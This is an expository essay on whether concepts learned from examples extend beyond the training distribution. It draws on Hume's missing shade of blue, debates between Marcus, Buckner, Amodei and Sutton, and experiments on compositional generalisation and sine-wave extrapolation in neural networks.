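# The limits of empiricist abstraction beyond the training distribution

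## What the question is and the answers on offer

Empiricism is the view that people get their general concepts, such as *dog*, *triangle* or *cause*, from experience. On this view, a person sees many dogs, for example, and abstracts from them an idea that also covers dogs they have never seen. For most of its history, the debate over empiricism was about the human mind. Since the revival of artificial neural networks around 2012, it has also been about machines, because a neural network starts with random settings and gets most of its abilities from examples.

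The psychologist Gary Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives a small example. A simple network is trained on four binary numbers, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, to output the same number it receives. It learns all four, and it also gives the right output for 1110, 1100 and 0110, which were not in its training data. But for 0011 it typically returns 0010, and for 1111 it returns 1110. Every number in its training data ended in 0, and the network still ends its answers in 0. A person who has seen the same four pairs answers 0011 and 1111.

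The four pairs do not settle who is right, because they fit both "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0". The person must be bringing something to the task, perhaps an assumption that the last digit works like the others, which raises the question of where that came from. More generally, does a concept abstracted from examples apply to cases unlike any of the examples, or does it only fill the gaps between them? If concepts do sometimes apply to such cases, did the learner need some knowledge before it started learning?

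### Abstraction, from Locke to neural networks

In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that all ideas come from sensation or from reflection, by which he meant the mind's observation of its own workings. David Hume later made a similar but more exact claim, which philosophers call the Copy Principle, that every simple idea, when it first appears, derives from a simple sensory impression. General ideas need a further step, called abstraction. Someone who has seen many triangles, large and small, somehow arrives at an idea that fits all of them.

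In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) points out that Locke and Hume often asserted that the mind extracts some piece of abstract knowledge from experience but could not explain how, and that critics accused empiricists of appealing to magic. Buckner thinks neural networks can supply part of the missing explanation. A network that extracts a general category from examples is a physical system performing the operation, and its designers can list everything that went into it. Such a network proves only that the operation is possible. Showing that people do it the same way takes a further argument, which Buckner bases on similarities between the structure of networks and that of the brain.

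### How a network learns from examples

Freeborn (2026) describes the general procedure in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. The learner receives pairs (*x*, *y*), each an input with its desired output, and has to find a function *f*<sub>θ</sub> that turns inputs into outputs. The θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, its weights. If the task is to spot cats in images of 28 by 28 pixels, *x* is a list of 784 pixel values and *y* is the label "cat" or "not cat". In gradient descent, a program computes the network's output for some of the examples, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers then try the network on test data, examples they held back, to find out whether it has picked up a regularity or merely memorised the training examples.

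Language models learn in the same way from text, with the passage so far as the input and the next word as the desired output. The text need not be English. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) writes solutions of the 15 puzzle, the sliding-tile game, as sentences in a language of 17 symbols. Each sentence has sixteen symbols for the starting board, then one for each move, then a full stop. A model that predicts the next symbol is predicting the next move. Bhatia suggests that if it can do so for any scrambled board, one could argue that it has learned to solve the puzzle.

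The *training distribution* is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which the learner's examples come. A test case is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if the training distribution would never or almost never produce it. Marcus's training distribution is the even binary numbers, so an odd number is OOD.

*Interpolation* means answering for a case that lies between cases already seen, and *extrapolation* means answering for a case outside their range. Which one a case requires depends on how the cases are represented. As a quantity, 0011 is 3, which lies between 2 and 4, both of which Marcus's network has seen. But the network works on digits, and the last digit was never 1 in the cases it saw, so for the network this is extrapolation. The choice of representation matters even more with richer data. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and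 LeCun, 2021) argues that, on a common geometrical definition, almost no new case in data of more than a hundred dimensions counts as interpolation. Saying that networks interpolate therefore means little unless one specifies the representation.

*Recombination* means handling a new combination of familiar features, as when a learner that has seen red squares and blue circles is shown a blue square.

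An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner settle on one generalisation when others fit its data equally well. The person who copies the last digit has one, and so does the network that writes 0. Every learner needs one, however well it fits the data. Freeborn cites experiments from 2017 in which networks with millions of weights learned completely random labels without error, although the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. The networks could have memorised the real labels too, so something besides the fit must have favoured the regular solution when there was one.

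A large language model's weights change during training and stay fixed afterwards, but the model can still pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This is called *in-context learning*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an early instance to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model of the GPT-2 generation would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers. It didn't do this very well, but it had never seen that exact task before.

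### How far a concept reaches, and what supplies the reach

People often conflate two questions about a learned concept. The first is which cases the learner can apply it to correctly, and how far those cases can be from the examples it learned from. The second is what explains the learner's success on those cases.

Marcus's network shows why they need separating, because there are at least four ways to repair it. An engineer could add odd numbers to the training data, or change the architecture so that the network applies the same weights to every digit and whatever it learns about the first digit holds for the last. The engineer could also write the rule "output equals input" into the system in advance, as the machine counterpart of innate knowledge. Or the system could look for a rule when it receives the unfamiliar number, for instance by listing several short rules, checking each against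 the four known pairs and keeping the simplest that fits. (Work done after training, on the new problem itself, is called *test-time adaptation*.) All four repaired systems would answer 0011, so a test that records only answers could not distinguish them.

A failure out of distribution does not by itself show that a learner lacked innate knowledge, since training on broader data might have prevented it. Success also does not show that experience was enough, since a designer may have built the crucial assumption into the architecture.

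### How much is innate, and how specific

Empiricists accept that some things are innate, so not every built-in structure refutes them. Marcus has at times described them as denying that anything is innate. Buckner quotes Marcus's 2018 formula, cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*), in which *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. On Marcus's account, an empiricist like Locke sets *k* and *r* to zero, keeps *a* very small and leaves the rest to *e*.

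Almost nobody has held that the mind starts with no structure at all, since such a mind could learn nothing from experience. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the strictest behaviourists were "knowingly and cheerfully" committed to innate mechanisms, because a creature needs drives, senses and reflexes before it can form associations. Locke's blank slate lacked innate ideas but had faculties for storing, comparing and combining the ideas that experience supplied.

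Buckner arranges the positions along a line, by how many innate concepts they propose and how specialised those concepts are. *Nativism* is the view that the mind starts with substantial knowledge, or with learning systems, for particular subject matters. Jerry Fodor, who once argued that even *carburetor* is innate in a sense, stands near one end. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis propose a long list of innate concepts or special learning systems, for tools, predators, disease, kinship and much else. The developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey propose only a handful of very general concepts, such as *object*, *agent* and *number*. Empiricists try to do without innate concepts while keeping the faculties.

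The answer then depends on what counts as particular. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, define a domain as a subject matter at which some part of the mind is directed, and they stress that domain specificity is distinct from innateness. A chess player's skill, for example, is specific to chess but took years to learn, so it doesn't support nativism, which needs structure that is both domain-specific and unlearned.

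Some cases are still hard to classify. In a public debate in 2017, Marcus challenged Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, over LeCun's best-known design. It has a built-in assumption that a shape stays the same when it moves across the image, which LeCun had described in 1989 as a priori knowledge of the task. Marcus took that as an admission of nativism. Buckner replies that the same assumption helps with any data that have a similar mathematical pattern, even if they have nothing to do with space, so it is a general bias and open to empiricists. By the same standard, Buckner is less comfortable with the program AlphaZero, because its designers set some of its parameters specifically for the game of Go. Whether the built-in structure also helps with tasks it wasn't designed for seems a workable test. It won't draw a sharp line, and Buckner admits that one referee's "slightly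 nativist" may be another's "mostly empiricist".

### Four answers

There are four main answers, and one person can hold two of them because they don't all address the same question. The claim that networks only interpolate is about how far networks can generalize beyond their training data. The other three are about what makes such generalization possible.

**Networks only interpolate.** Marcus is the best-known holder. Besides the odd numbers, Marcus cites image classifiers that recognise school buses in general but miss one lying on its side on a snowy road. *Pointillistic* is Marcus's word for this sort of competence: right at many points and wrong, unpredictably, at others that look much the same. A more sweeping version appears in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026), which starts from a theorem about what networks can represent. Take any continuous function *f* on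 a closed and bounded region *K* of the input space, and any margin ε > 0. Then there is a network *g* that stays within the margin throughout the region:

sup<sub>*x*∈*K*</sub> |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε

The theorem's guarantee applies only within *K*. It is no evidence that networks fail outside *K*, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that a network has learned nothing about inputs outside the support of its data. What networks do there depends on their inductive bias, and finding out requires an experiment.

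If a network only interpolates, its accuracy should fall sharply wherever test cases leave the training distribution, and more data should only move the edge. When it seems to succeed far outside, the explanation should be either *contamination*, meaning test material or close copies of it in the training data, or that another part of the system produced the result. Marcus has offered the second explanation for the mathematics of 2026. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) says that a large batch of new results from OpenAI might be a step towards general intelligence, or might owe everything to Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and have no generality outside such a checkable field. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the proof by the mathematician Alpöge and the AI model Claude amazing, and gives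 much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance, Lean and Lean's large library of formal mathematics. This may be correct, but it is a much weaker claim than that the network only interpolates, because the combined system may still have reached something new, and the dispute is then about which component was responsible.

**Core knowledge must come first.** Buckner attributes to Spelke and Carey the view that children learn so much from so little because evolution has already supplied a few systems for thinking about objects, agents, number and the like. Buckner counts the AI researchers François Chollet and Melanie Mitchell among those who look to this work for guidance. Marcus belongs here too, because his remedy for networks that only interpolate is to give machines structured internal models of the world and substantial knowledge.

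The core knowledge view predicts that a learner without the core systems, given only a newborn animal's experience, will not develop the abilities that newborns show. This prediction makes the view unusually open to refutation. In the talk *Radical Empiricism*, the psychologist Justin Wood reports that general-purpose networks trained on simulated experience from before and after birth do develop object recognition, imprinting and social preferences. If the simulation closely matches real experience, this is direct evidence that at least those abilities don't require core knowledge, though it would not show that the animals themselves lack it.

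**General faculties suffice.** On this view, the mind starts with general faculties such as perception, memory, imagination, attention and reflection, but no knowledge of particular subjects. Buckner calls this "origin empiricism" because it concerns where the mind's first concepts originate; the more usual name is *moderate empiricism*. Buckner replaces Hume's Copy Principle with a Transformation Principle, which holds that the mind's simple concepts, when they first appear, derive from systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions. This allows a faculty to reshape what the senses deliver, as long as it was not made for one particular subject, such as faces or biological kinds. For machines, Buckner recommends several partly independent networks, each with its own wiring or learning rule and each playing the role of one faculty. Buckner calls this the "(Do)main General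 Modular Architecture", or DoGMA, a deliberate pun to remind empiricists that it is a hypothesis.

Buckner also proposes a test, which is to build some agents with abstract knowledge programmed in and others with only general faculties, then compare them on the same tasks. If moderate empiricism is right, adding a general component such as a memory should help a network generalize further in several unrelated subjects at once, and the agents with only general faculties should match the ones with programmed knowledge. It would count against the view if some failure persisted through every general improvement and disappeared only when someone programmed in what an object or a number is.

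**Broad data and scale suffice.** Amodei holds this view, and argued in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that clever methods matter little compared with a few basic factors: the amount of computation, the quantity, breadth and quality of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. The breadth of the data is the most relevant factor here. Amodei recalled to Patel that GPT-1, which learned from a narrow body of literary text, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, and that generalisation began to appear with GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of internet text. Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, as training spreads from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks.

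So reach should grow with the breadth of training and extend to tasks that nobody trained for. Patel asked why, if models can learn on the fly, companies build special training environments to teach them one office program after another. Amodei answered that the aim is generalisation, as it was with text, and not coverage of every skill. One could check this by seeing whether each new kind of task needs less dedicated training than the one before. Amodei does not claim that people learn this way. On Amodei's account, human brains get many of their assumptions from evolution, while language models begin much closer to a blank slate, and their training falls somewhere between evolution and a single lifetime of learning. A nativist about people could accept all of that and still doubt that anyone needs to program core knowledge into a machine.

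Amodei and many others cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, in support of their view. The essay reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built in their own understanding of the field, which helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning that used far more computation then overtook this approach. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover ways of thinking about space, objects or other agents, not those ways of thinking themselves. This conclusion directly opposes programming core knowledge into machines. Marcus objects that the examples come from closed domains like games and speech recognition, where common sense about an open-ended world hardly matters.

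But Sutton does not claim in the essay that broad data will produce generalisation, and he does not believe it. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but that nothing in it makes the solution generalise well. When networks do transfer what they have learned, he said, it is because researchers tinkered with them until they did. He hopes for agents that keep learning from the consequences of their actions. Sutton agrees with Amodei in opposing built-in knowledge, and with Marcus that present networks generalise poorly.

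### Three grades of novelty

"Unlike anything experienced" covers different degrees of novelty, and an answer that holds for mild novelty may fail for severe novelty. The mildest degree is a new instance of a known kind, such as another photograph of a cat or another scrambled board of the 15 puzzle. The next is a new combination of known parts. The overturned school bus may be an example, if the classifier's training data included buses, snowy roads and objects on their sides, but never together.

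The highest grade is a new concept, which a learner cannot reach just by filling gaps or rearranging what it has. Buckner mentions an example that challenges the view that empiricism ties the mind to its past experience. Einstein credited Hume's writings, among others, with helping him discover that whether two events are simultaneous depends on the observer's motion. Kant had thought that absolute simultaneity followed from the mind's own conception of space and time. Einstein reasoned that if people had instead learned the concept from experience, it might fail in conditions far from that experience, such as speeds close to that of light.

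A case's grade may not match its distance from the training data. To a person, 0011 is just another binary number, a new instance of the mildest sort, but it was outside the range of examples Marcus's network could have been trained on. Grading a test also requires knowing what the learner had already seen. Outsiders usually do not know this for large language models, and Sutton complained to Patel that this makes the models a poor way to do science. Experimenters who want a clear answer often use small networks, for which they can list every training example.

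## An idea without a matching experience: Hume's missing shade of blue

Hume's missing shade of blue is a counterexample to his own Copy Principle in which the reader knows exactly what the learner has seen, as if given a list of a network's training examples. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume divides everything in the mind into impressions, which are sensations, passions and emotions as people first feel them, and ideas, the fainter copies that people use in thinking. Simple ideas have no parts, while complex ideas can be divided, as the idea of an apple can be divided into a distinct colour, taste and smell. Complex ideas need not match any experience. Hume could picture the New Jerusalem, with golden pavement and ruby walls, without having seen such a city. The Copy Principle covers only simple ideas, and says that each comes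 from an impression and resembles it. His evidence is that the impression always comes first, and that people who lack an experience also lack the idea. Someone born blind has no idea of colours, and nobody knows the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one.

Hume then imagines a person who has been able to see for thirty years and knows every colour except one shade of blue. Someone lays out all the other shades of blue, from the deepest to the lightest. The person will notice a gap, because the two shades on either side of it differ more than any other neighbours do. Hume expects few people to deny that the person can form an idea of the missing shade by imagination alone, and he concedes that simple ideas do not always come from matching impressions. But he considers the case too unusual to justify changing the general rule. He repeats both the example and the dismissal almost word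 for word in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

### Why one shade matters

Hume also uses the Copy Principle to test whether terms have meaning. In the *Enquiry*, he recommends asking which impression a suspicious philosophical term's idea comes from. If there is none, the term probably has no meaning. The *Treatise* applies this test to substance, the "something" that supposedly underlies an object's qualities. Substance is not a colour, sound, taste or passion, so Hume concludes that people have no idea of it beyond a collection of qualities. But if one simple idea can arise without a matching impression, a believer in substance can claim that the idea of substance does too.

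Johnson (1984), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra*, argues that the case is not unusual. On this view, all simple ideas fall into series of resembling members, so people should also be able to supply missing sounds, tastes and smells. Johnson adds that people should be able to imagine sounds too high for any human ear, but this does not follow. A person might well be able to supply the missing shade, which only requires interpolating between shades they have seen, yet be unable to extrapolate to a sound above the range of hearing.

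The example also works only if the missing shade is a separate idea, since otherwise the person would already have it. Hume argues that if neighbouring shades shared one idea, a series of small steps would make the deepest blue the same as the lightest. *Hume's Colors and Newton's Colored Lights* defends him against the philosopher Eric Schliesser, who pointed out in 2004 that Isaac Newton's prisms produced a series of lights whose neighbours no eye can tell apart. A colour can therefore pass by invisible steps into a very different one, which Hume had called absurd. The paper's defence is that Hume was writing about impressions, not light, and that two rays that look the same produce one impression. This clears him of a mistake in optics but leaves a logical difficulty. If A looks the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different, then looking the same cannot mean being the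 same impression. Hume seems to assume that blue has a finite number of shades, and the difficulty disappears if each shade also looks different from the next.

### Readings of the exception

Some commentators deny that the missing shade is an exception. According to Johnson's survey, some argue that nobody could check whether the person had formed the right idea before seeing the shade. Others say the person forms the idea by ordinary mental operations, noticing how much each shade differs from its neighbour and then adding that much lightness to the shade on the dark side of the gap. Johnson replies that Hume himself admits the exception, and that explaining how it arises does not remove it. Locke would have said that the shade is only a variety of the idea of blue, and so not a new simple idea, but Hume's argument about small steps rules that out.

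In 1978 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that having an idea of a shade means being able to recognise it. Someone who has seen all the other blues could surely recognise the missing one. Nelson (1989), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed*, objects that this makes the case harmless, whereas Hume calls it contradictory. The objection seems right as a reading of Hume. But Cummins's definition is useful for comparing learners, because an experimenter can test recognition but cannot inspect a mental image.

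Nelson thinks Hume never meant the shade as a real exception. Hume wanted his principle to be an empirical discovery, and he held that people can always conceive of an exception to an empirical truth. On this reading, the shade only shows that the principle isn't true by definition. But Hume could have made that point in one sentence, and when he writes that simple ideas "are not always derived" from impressions, he seems to be describing what actually happens. Nelson also notices that nobody can be certain of never having seen a particular shade, a practical problem that later became familiar as contamination. The only safe subject would be someone born blind who had just gained sight, and that person wouldn't understand the question.

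A more promising approach is to accept the exception and try to limit it. Johnson considers whether the exception depends on the thirty years of sight. Long experience might build up a habit of arranging colours in order, and that habit would then supply the missing shade. If so, young children should be unable to imagine the shade, and people with different experiences should arrange colours differently. Johnson knows of no evidence for the first prediction and cites evidence against the second. Navaho speakers use one word for what English speakers call blue and green, yet speakers of different languages put colour samples in the same order. Johnson concludes that colours' relations to one another are essential to them, and that nobody could acquire a usable idea of just one colour. The sorting results don't quite establish this, because people were looking at the colours they sorted, and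 a visual system shared by all humans would also explain the results. In that case, the order of the colours is an inductive bias that people bring to their experience.

Hume notes in the *Treatise* that simple ideas can resemble each other to different degrees, even though they have no parts to share. Blue, for example, resembles green more than it resembles scarlet. Robert Fogelin argued that this makes the exception safe to ignore, because colours form an organised space and a person who knows the space can fill a gap in it. The idea of substance has no such neighbours, so the exception doesn't help to defend it. This seems the best reading, but it changes Hume's principle, because a simple idea can now come either from its own impression or from a place among other impressions. Narita (2015), in a Japanese paper on Hume's first principle and the missing shade, divides the principle into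 two claims, which fits this reading. The shade contradicts the claim that impressions cause simple ideas, but not the claim that the two resemble each other.

It is unclear whether Hume can explain the space. He holds that a white marble globe's colour and shape are not really separate, and that people learn to distinguish them by comparing the globe with a black globe and a white cube, which resemble it in different ways. Hume calls this a distinction of reason, and one could try to treat the depth of a blue in the same way. Baxter (2011), in *Hume, Distinctions of Reason, and Differential Resemblance*, concludes that this account leads to a contradiction, because Hume identifies both ways of resembling with the globe itself. Admitting some complexity even in simple things would apparently avoid the contradiction. A shade might then have a hue and a lightness, and the missing shade would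 be a familiar hue at an intermediate lightness.

### What the imagination can do

Hume lists four operations by which the imagination makes new ideas from old ones: compounding, transposing, augmenting and diminishing. Compounding joins ideas, as when someone combines gold and mountain into a golden mountain, or gives a horse the virtue that people know from their own feelings. Transposing rearranges parts, and the winged horses of the *Treatise* need both operations. The results are new combinations of known parts, the middle grade of novelty. Augmenting and diminishing change an amount. A very small or very large horse is only a new instance of a known kind, the mildest grade of novelty, although imagining a horse larger than any the person has seen already requires extrapolation in size.

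The missing shade is also only a new instance, but it fits the list badly. *Critique of first argument against the thesis* suggests that a lighter blue might count as a diminished darker one, but notes that this won't work for a colour between blue and green. Hume lets the mind change quantities but apparently not interpolate between two qualities. So his account can easily handle a golden mountain, which nobody has ever seen, but struggles with a shade that differs only slightly from its neighbours.

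Hume's boldest use of these operations is to explain the idea of God. A person reflects on the goodness and wisdom in their own mind and augments these qualities without limit. This is extrapolation, because the person knows some degrees of wisdom and what it is for one to exceed another, and continues the series past every known case. If it works, augmenting produces a new concept, the highest grade of novelty.

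But it is unclear what idea a person forms by augmenting human wisdom without limit. The *Treatise* argues that nobody can conceive of a quality without some precise degree of it, and unlimited wisdom has no precise degree. Hume's treatment of large numbers suggests a solution. He says people have no adequate idea of a thousand, only a power to produce one by means of the decimal system. The idea of God could likewise be a power to think of a wisdom greater than any given one, without a picture of unlimited wisdom itself. The person who imagines the missing shade can later check it against a sample, but no experience could show whether human wisdom, augmented without limit, resembles God's.

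Clatterbuck (2023), in *Hume's Externalist Gambit*, discusses a related worry about ordinary general ideas. For Hume, thinking about triangles in general means picturing one particular triangle while being ready to picture others. If someone pictures an equilateral triangle and concludes that the angles of a triangle are always equal, triangles of other shapes come to mind and refute the conclusion. But if only triangles the person has already seen can come to mind, the general idea merely summarises past cases. On Clatterbuck's reading, Hume answers this worry by appealing to language. Using the same word for many objects makes what they have in common more noticeable, so the word can also bring to mind new objects that share it. People then learn that words in general stand for kinds, and can generalise from one labelled example. Clatterbuck cites a 2007 experiment by Gary Lupyan and colleagues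 in which people learned categories better when the categories had names. Hume's answer, on this reading, accounts for new instances of a kind, provided that the learner can already perceive the relevant feature.

### Generative networks as imagination

Buckner proposes that generative networks show how the faculty of imagination could work. In one kind, the generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space, into an image. A second network is trained to distinguish these images from real photographs, and each network improves by competing with the other. After training, nearby points usually produce similar images. Moving from one point to another produces a series of intermediate images, most of which match nothing in the training data. A generator that had learned the blues on both sides of a gap could produce the missing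 shade this way. To explain new combinations of ideas, Buckner relies more on transformers, the networks behind language models, which also let image generators follow written descriptions.

*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary from a 2024 roundtable on Buckner's book, disputes both halves of the proposal. Buckner uses GANs to answer a problem that Jerry Fodor raised for Hume. If a person associates bells with food, the thought of a bell has to produce the thought of food, but nothing in the thought of a bell records what accompanied bells in the past. A GAN performs a different task, turning the general notion of a bell into a picture of a particular bell. An empiricist could reply that a network stores its past associations in its weights, so each thought need not record them. Clatterbuck's reading of Hume offers a similar answer, that an association is just one idea's tendency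 to cause another. The commentary notes, however, that Fodor saw an important difference between Hume's view of the mind and that of modern network researchers, so an answer that works for networks may not work for Hume.

The second objection is empirical. The commentary reports tests that Lewis and colleagues ran on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions and forms part of several image generators. CLIP was right more than 92% of the time on descriptions like "red cube", including new ones. On new cases, it scored 31.4% with two coloured objects and zero with relations such as "cube behind cylinder". But it scored only 26.8% on the relations in its training set. Since it had hardly learned those, its failure on new ones is weak evidence of how it handles new combinations. A study by Zhang and Lewis gives better evidence, because some modified versions of CLIP learned the training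 cases perfectly and still got every other case wrong, in a world of just three shapes and four spatial relations.

These results come from models released between 2021 and 2023, and image generators have since become much better at following such descriptions. But as with language models, outsiders rarely know what is in the training data, so the clearest evidence comes from small networks.

### Withholding combinations on purpose

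In *The role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero and colleagues used two image datasets. The first, dSprites, has 737,280 images, one for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 × 32 positions. The second has 480,000 images of coloured three-dimensional objects. Their networks were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from it. Many researchers hoped that a network would recombine features well if its list was disentangled, with one number for shape, another for size and so on.

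The team withheld some images from training and then tested whether the networks could rebuild them. In the easiest condition, they withheld a small set of images that shared particular values of all the features. In a harder one, they withheld a whole range of combinations, such as every square in the right half of the picture, while other shapes still appeared there. In the hardest, nothing appeared on the right during training. The networks succeeded only in the easiest condition, however disentangled their lists were. Giving the second half of the network the correct shape, size and position directly did not help. So a network can have a separate number for each feature and still be unable to draw a new combination of them.

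In a larger study, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2022), Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 methods and four datasets, to read features such as size and position from images. They tested the models on new combinations of feature values, on values beyond the training range, and on values missing from the middle of the range, much like Hume's example. Accuracy was much lower in all three kinds of test than on randomly chosen test images, so these networks did not reliably fill gaps either. For values beyond the range, they tended to give answers inside it, much as Marcus's network kept ending its answers in 0. When only one feature was unfamiliar, the models still read the others fairly well.

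Later results were more encouraging. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero and colleagues found that networks succeeded on new combinations if training had left out few enough images, or if the features controlled separate parts of the picture. Okawa and colleagues, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), trained diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise, on simple objects of different shapes, colours and sizes. The models learned to draw combinations missing from the training data, but this took longer and the ability appeared suddenly. A correct picture needs every feature to be right at once, so the success rates multiply. If each of three features is right half the time, the whole picture is right about 12% of the time, and if each is right 90% of the time, this rises to about 73%. A network tested too early could therefore appear unable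 to recombine features. Much larger networks can still fail on more realistic material, including video models that fail on unseen combinations of physical properties.

### A guarantee for some new combinations

Lachapelle and colleagues, in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), proved that certain networks must get new combinations right. A decoder is the part of a network that turns a list of numbers *z* into an image. It is additive if it draws the image in separate layers and adds them together, pixel by pixel:

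*f*(*z*) = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f*<sub>k</sub>(*z*<sub>k</sub>)

Each *z*<sub>i</sub> is a group of one or more numbers, such as all those describing one object. Suppose that the real images and the learned decoder both have this additive structure, and that the network reproduces all the training images exactly. Suppose also that the training cases form one connected region and that the functions are sufficiently nonlinear, in a sense the paper defines. Then the network has found the true groups, though perhaps in a different order and with a different encoding for each, and it can correctly draw any combination of group values as long as each value appeared somewhere in training. The paper calls this extrapolation, but in the terms used here it is recombination.

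A small example shows why adding helps. Take cards whose left half shows a circle, square, triangle or star, and whose right half shows a dot at height 1, 2, 3 or 4. There are sixteen possible cards. Write *a* for the picture of the shape and *b* for the picture of the dot, so that each card is *a* + *b*. If the learner has never seen the star with the dot at height 4, it can work the card out from three others:

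(star, 1) + (circle, 4) − (circle, 1) = *a*(star) + *b*(4)

The circle and the dot at height 1 cancel out. We can find how many cards the learner needs by drawing a line between each shape and height that appear together in training. If the lines connect all eight shapes and heights, directly or through others, the learner can work out every missing card. Seven well-chosen cards are enough, so training can leave out nine of the sixteen.

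Eight cards are not enough if they are badly chosen. Suppose circles and squares appear only with heights 1 and 2, and triangles and stars only with heights 3 and 4. The learner could add a smudge *c* to its pictures of the triangle and star, and subtract it from its pictures of heights 3 and 4. It would still reproduce every training card correctly, but it would draw the circle at height 3 as *a*(circle) + *b*(3) − *c*. The theorem excludes this kind of case by requiring a connected region. The theorem also covers a harder problem than the example does, because its learner does not know in advance which features make up an image.

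The same sum fails when the shape itself can move to one of four places on the card. Adding a star at place 1 to a circle at place 4 and subtracting a circle at place 1 leaves a circle at place 4 and, at place 1, a star with a circle cut out of it. The shape and position of a single object are not additive, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the squares that Montero and colleagues withheld. A network for that task needs a different bias, such as LeCun's assumption that moving a shape does not change it. Two separate objects are additive as long as neither hides the other. Lachapelle and colleagues trained networks on pictures of two balls that moved up and down but were never both in the upper half. Unlike an ordinary decoder, the additive decoder could draw both balls there.

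In both Hume's golden mountain and the example of the two balls, each ingredient has appeared separately. The theorem's guarantee does not extend to the missing shade, because no training image contains that value of blue. To produce it, a learner must also assume that colours change smoothly from one shade to the next.

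## A sine wave continued past the training interval

A learner that expects similar cases to have similar answers can fill a gap between two shades of blue. That expectation helps much less past the end of a series, where known cases lie on only one side. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* with the function sin(x), which rises and falls between −1 and 1 and repeats every 2π. They used a network with five hidden layers of 256 units each and trained it on 128 exact values from one full cycle, between −π and π, for 3,000 passes through the data. They then tested it on the next cycle, from π to 3π.

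The network's average error was 0.3% of the average size of the correct values inside the training interval and 155.9% outside it. Outside the interval, always predicting 0 would have given a smaller error, 100%. The network's predictions there followed a smooth curve that eventually levelled off instead of rising and falling again.

Aguilar and colleagues also trained an identical network on the same data, but gave it the pair (sin x, cos x) in place of x. Its error was 0.3% both inside and outside the training interval. The pair gives the point at angle x on a circle of radius 1. As x goes from −π to π, the point travels once round the circle, and as x goes from π to 3π, it travels round the same circle again. An input of 7, for example, gives the same pair as 7 − 2π, or about 0.72, which is inside the training interval. The test therefore requires extrapolation when the network is given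 x, but only interpolation when it is given the pair. If the 128 test points had the same even spacing as the training points, each would coincide with a training point, and the network would not even need to interpolate.

The second network received the answer as one of its inputs, since sin x is the first number in the pair, but the method also works when the answer is not among the inputs. For the function sin(x)·cos(2x), a network that received the sines and cosines of x and 2x had an error of 2.5% outside the training interval. Linear regression on the same inputs had an error of about 82%, because it can add its inputs but cannot multiply them. For both functions, the experimenters used the inputs to give the network the information that the function repeats every 2π.

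### Why the data cannot fix the continuation

No amount of data from the interval could have supplied that information. Let *f* be any function that fits the data, and let *b*(x) be 0 for x between −π and π and (|x| − π)³ everywhere else. For any number *c*, the function

*h*(x) = *f*(x) + *c*·*b*(x)

is identical to *f* throughout the interval. Now pick any input x* outside the interval and any value *v*. Setting *c* = (*v* − *f*(x*)) / *b*(x*) makes *h*(x*) equal to *v*. So even a learner that had seen every point in the interval could not rule out any value at x*.

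It is hard to state a general rule that excludes *h* as contrived, even though it changes its behaviour exactly where the data stop. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty in 1954 with the word "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". Which pattern looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with, and for a network it depends on how the inputs are represented. If a network receives positions on a circle, the sine wave is a very simple function, but the network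 cannot represent the straight line y = x, because x and x + 2π are the same input.

The sine wave also has a rival that nobody would call contrived:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π, this polynomial stays within 0.007 of sin x. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. When Aguilar and colleagues trained the first kind of network on the polynomial instead of the sine, its error outside the interval was 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial. The network continued past the interval in much the same way as it had after training on the sine.

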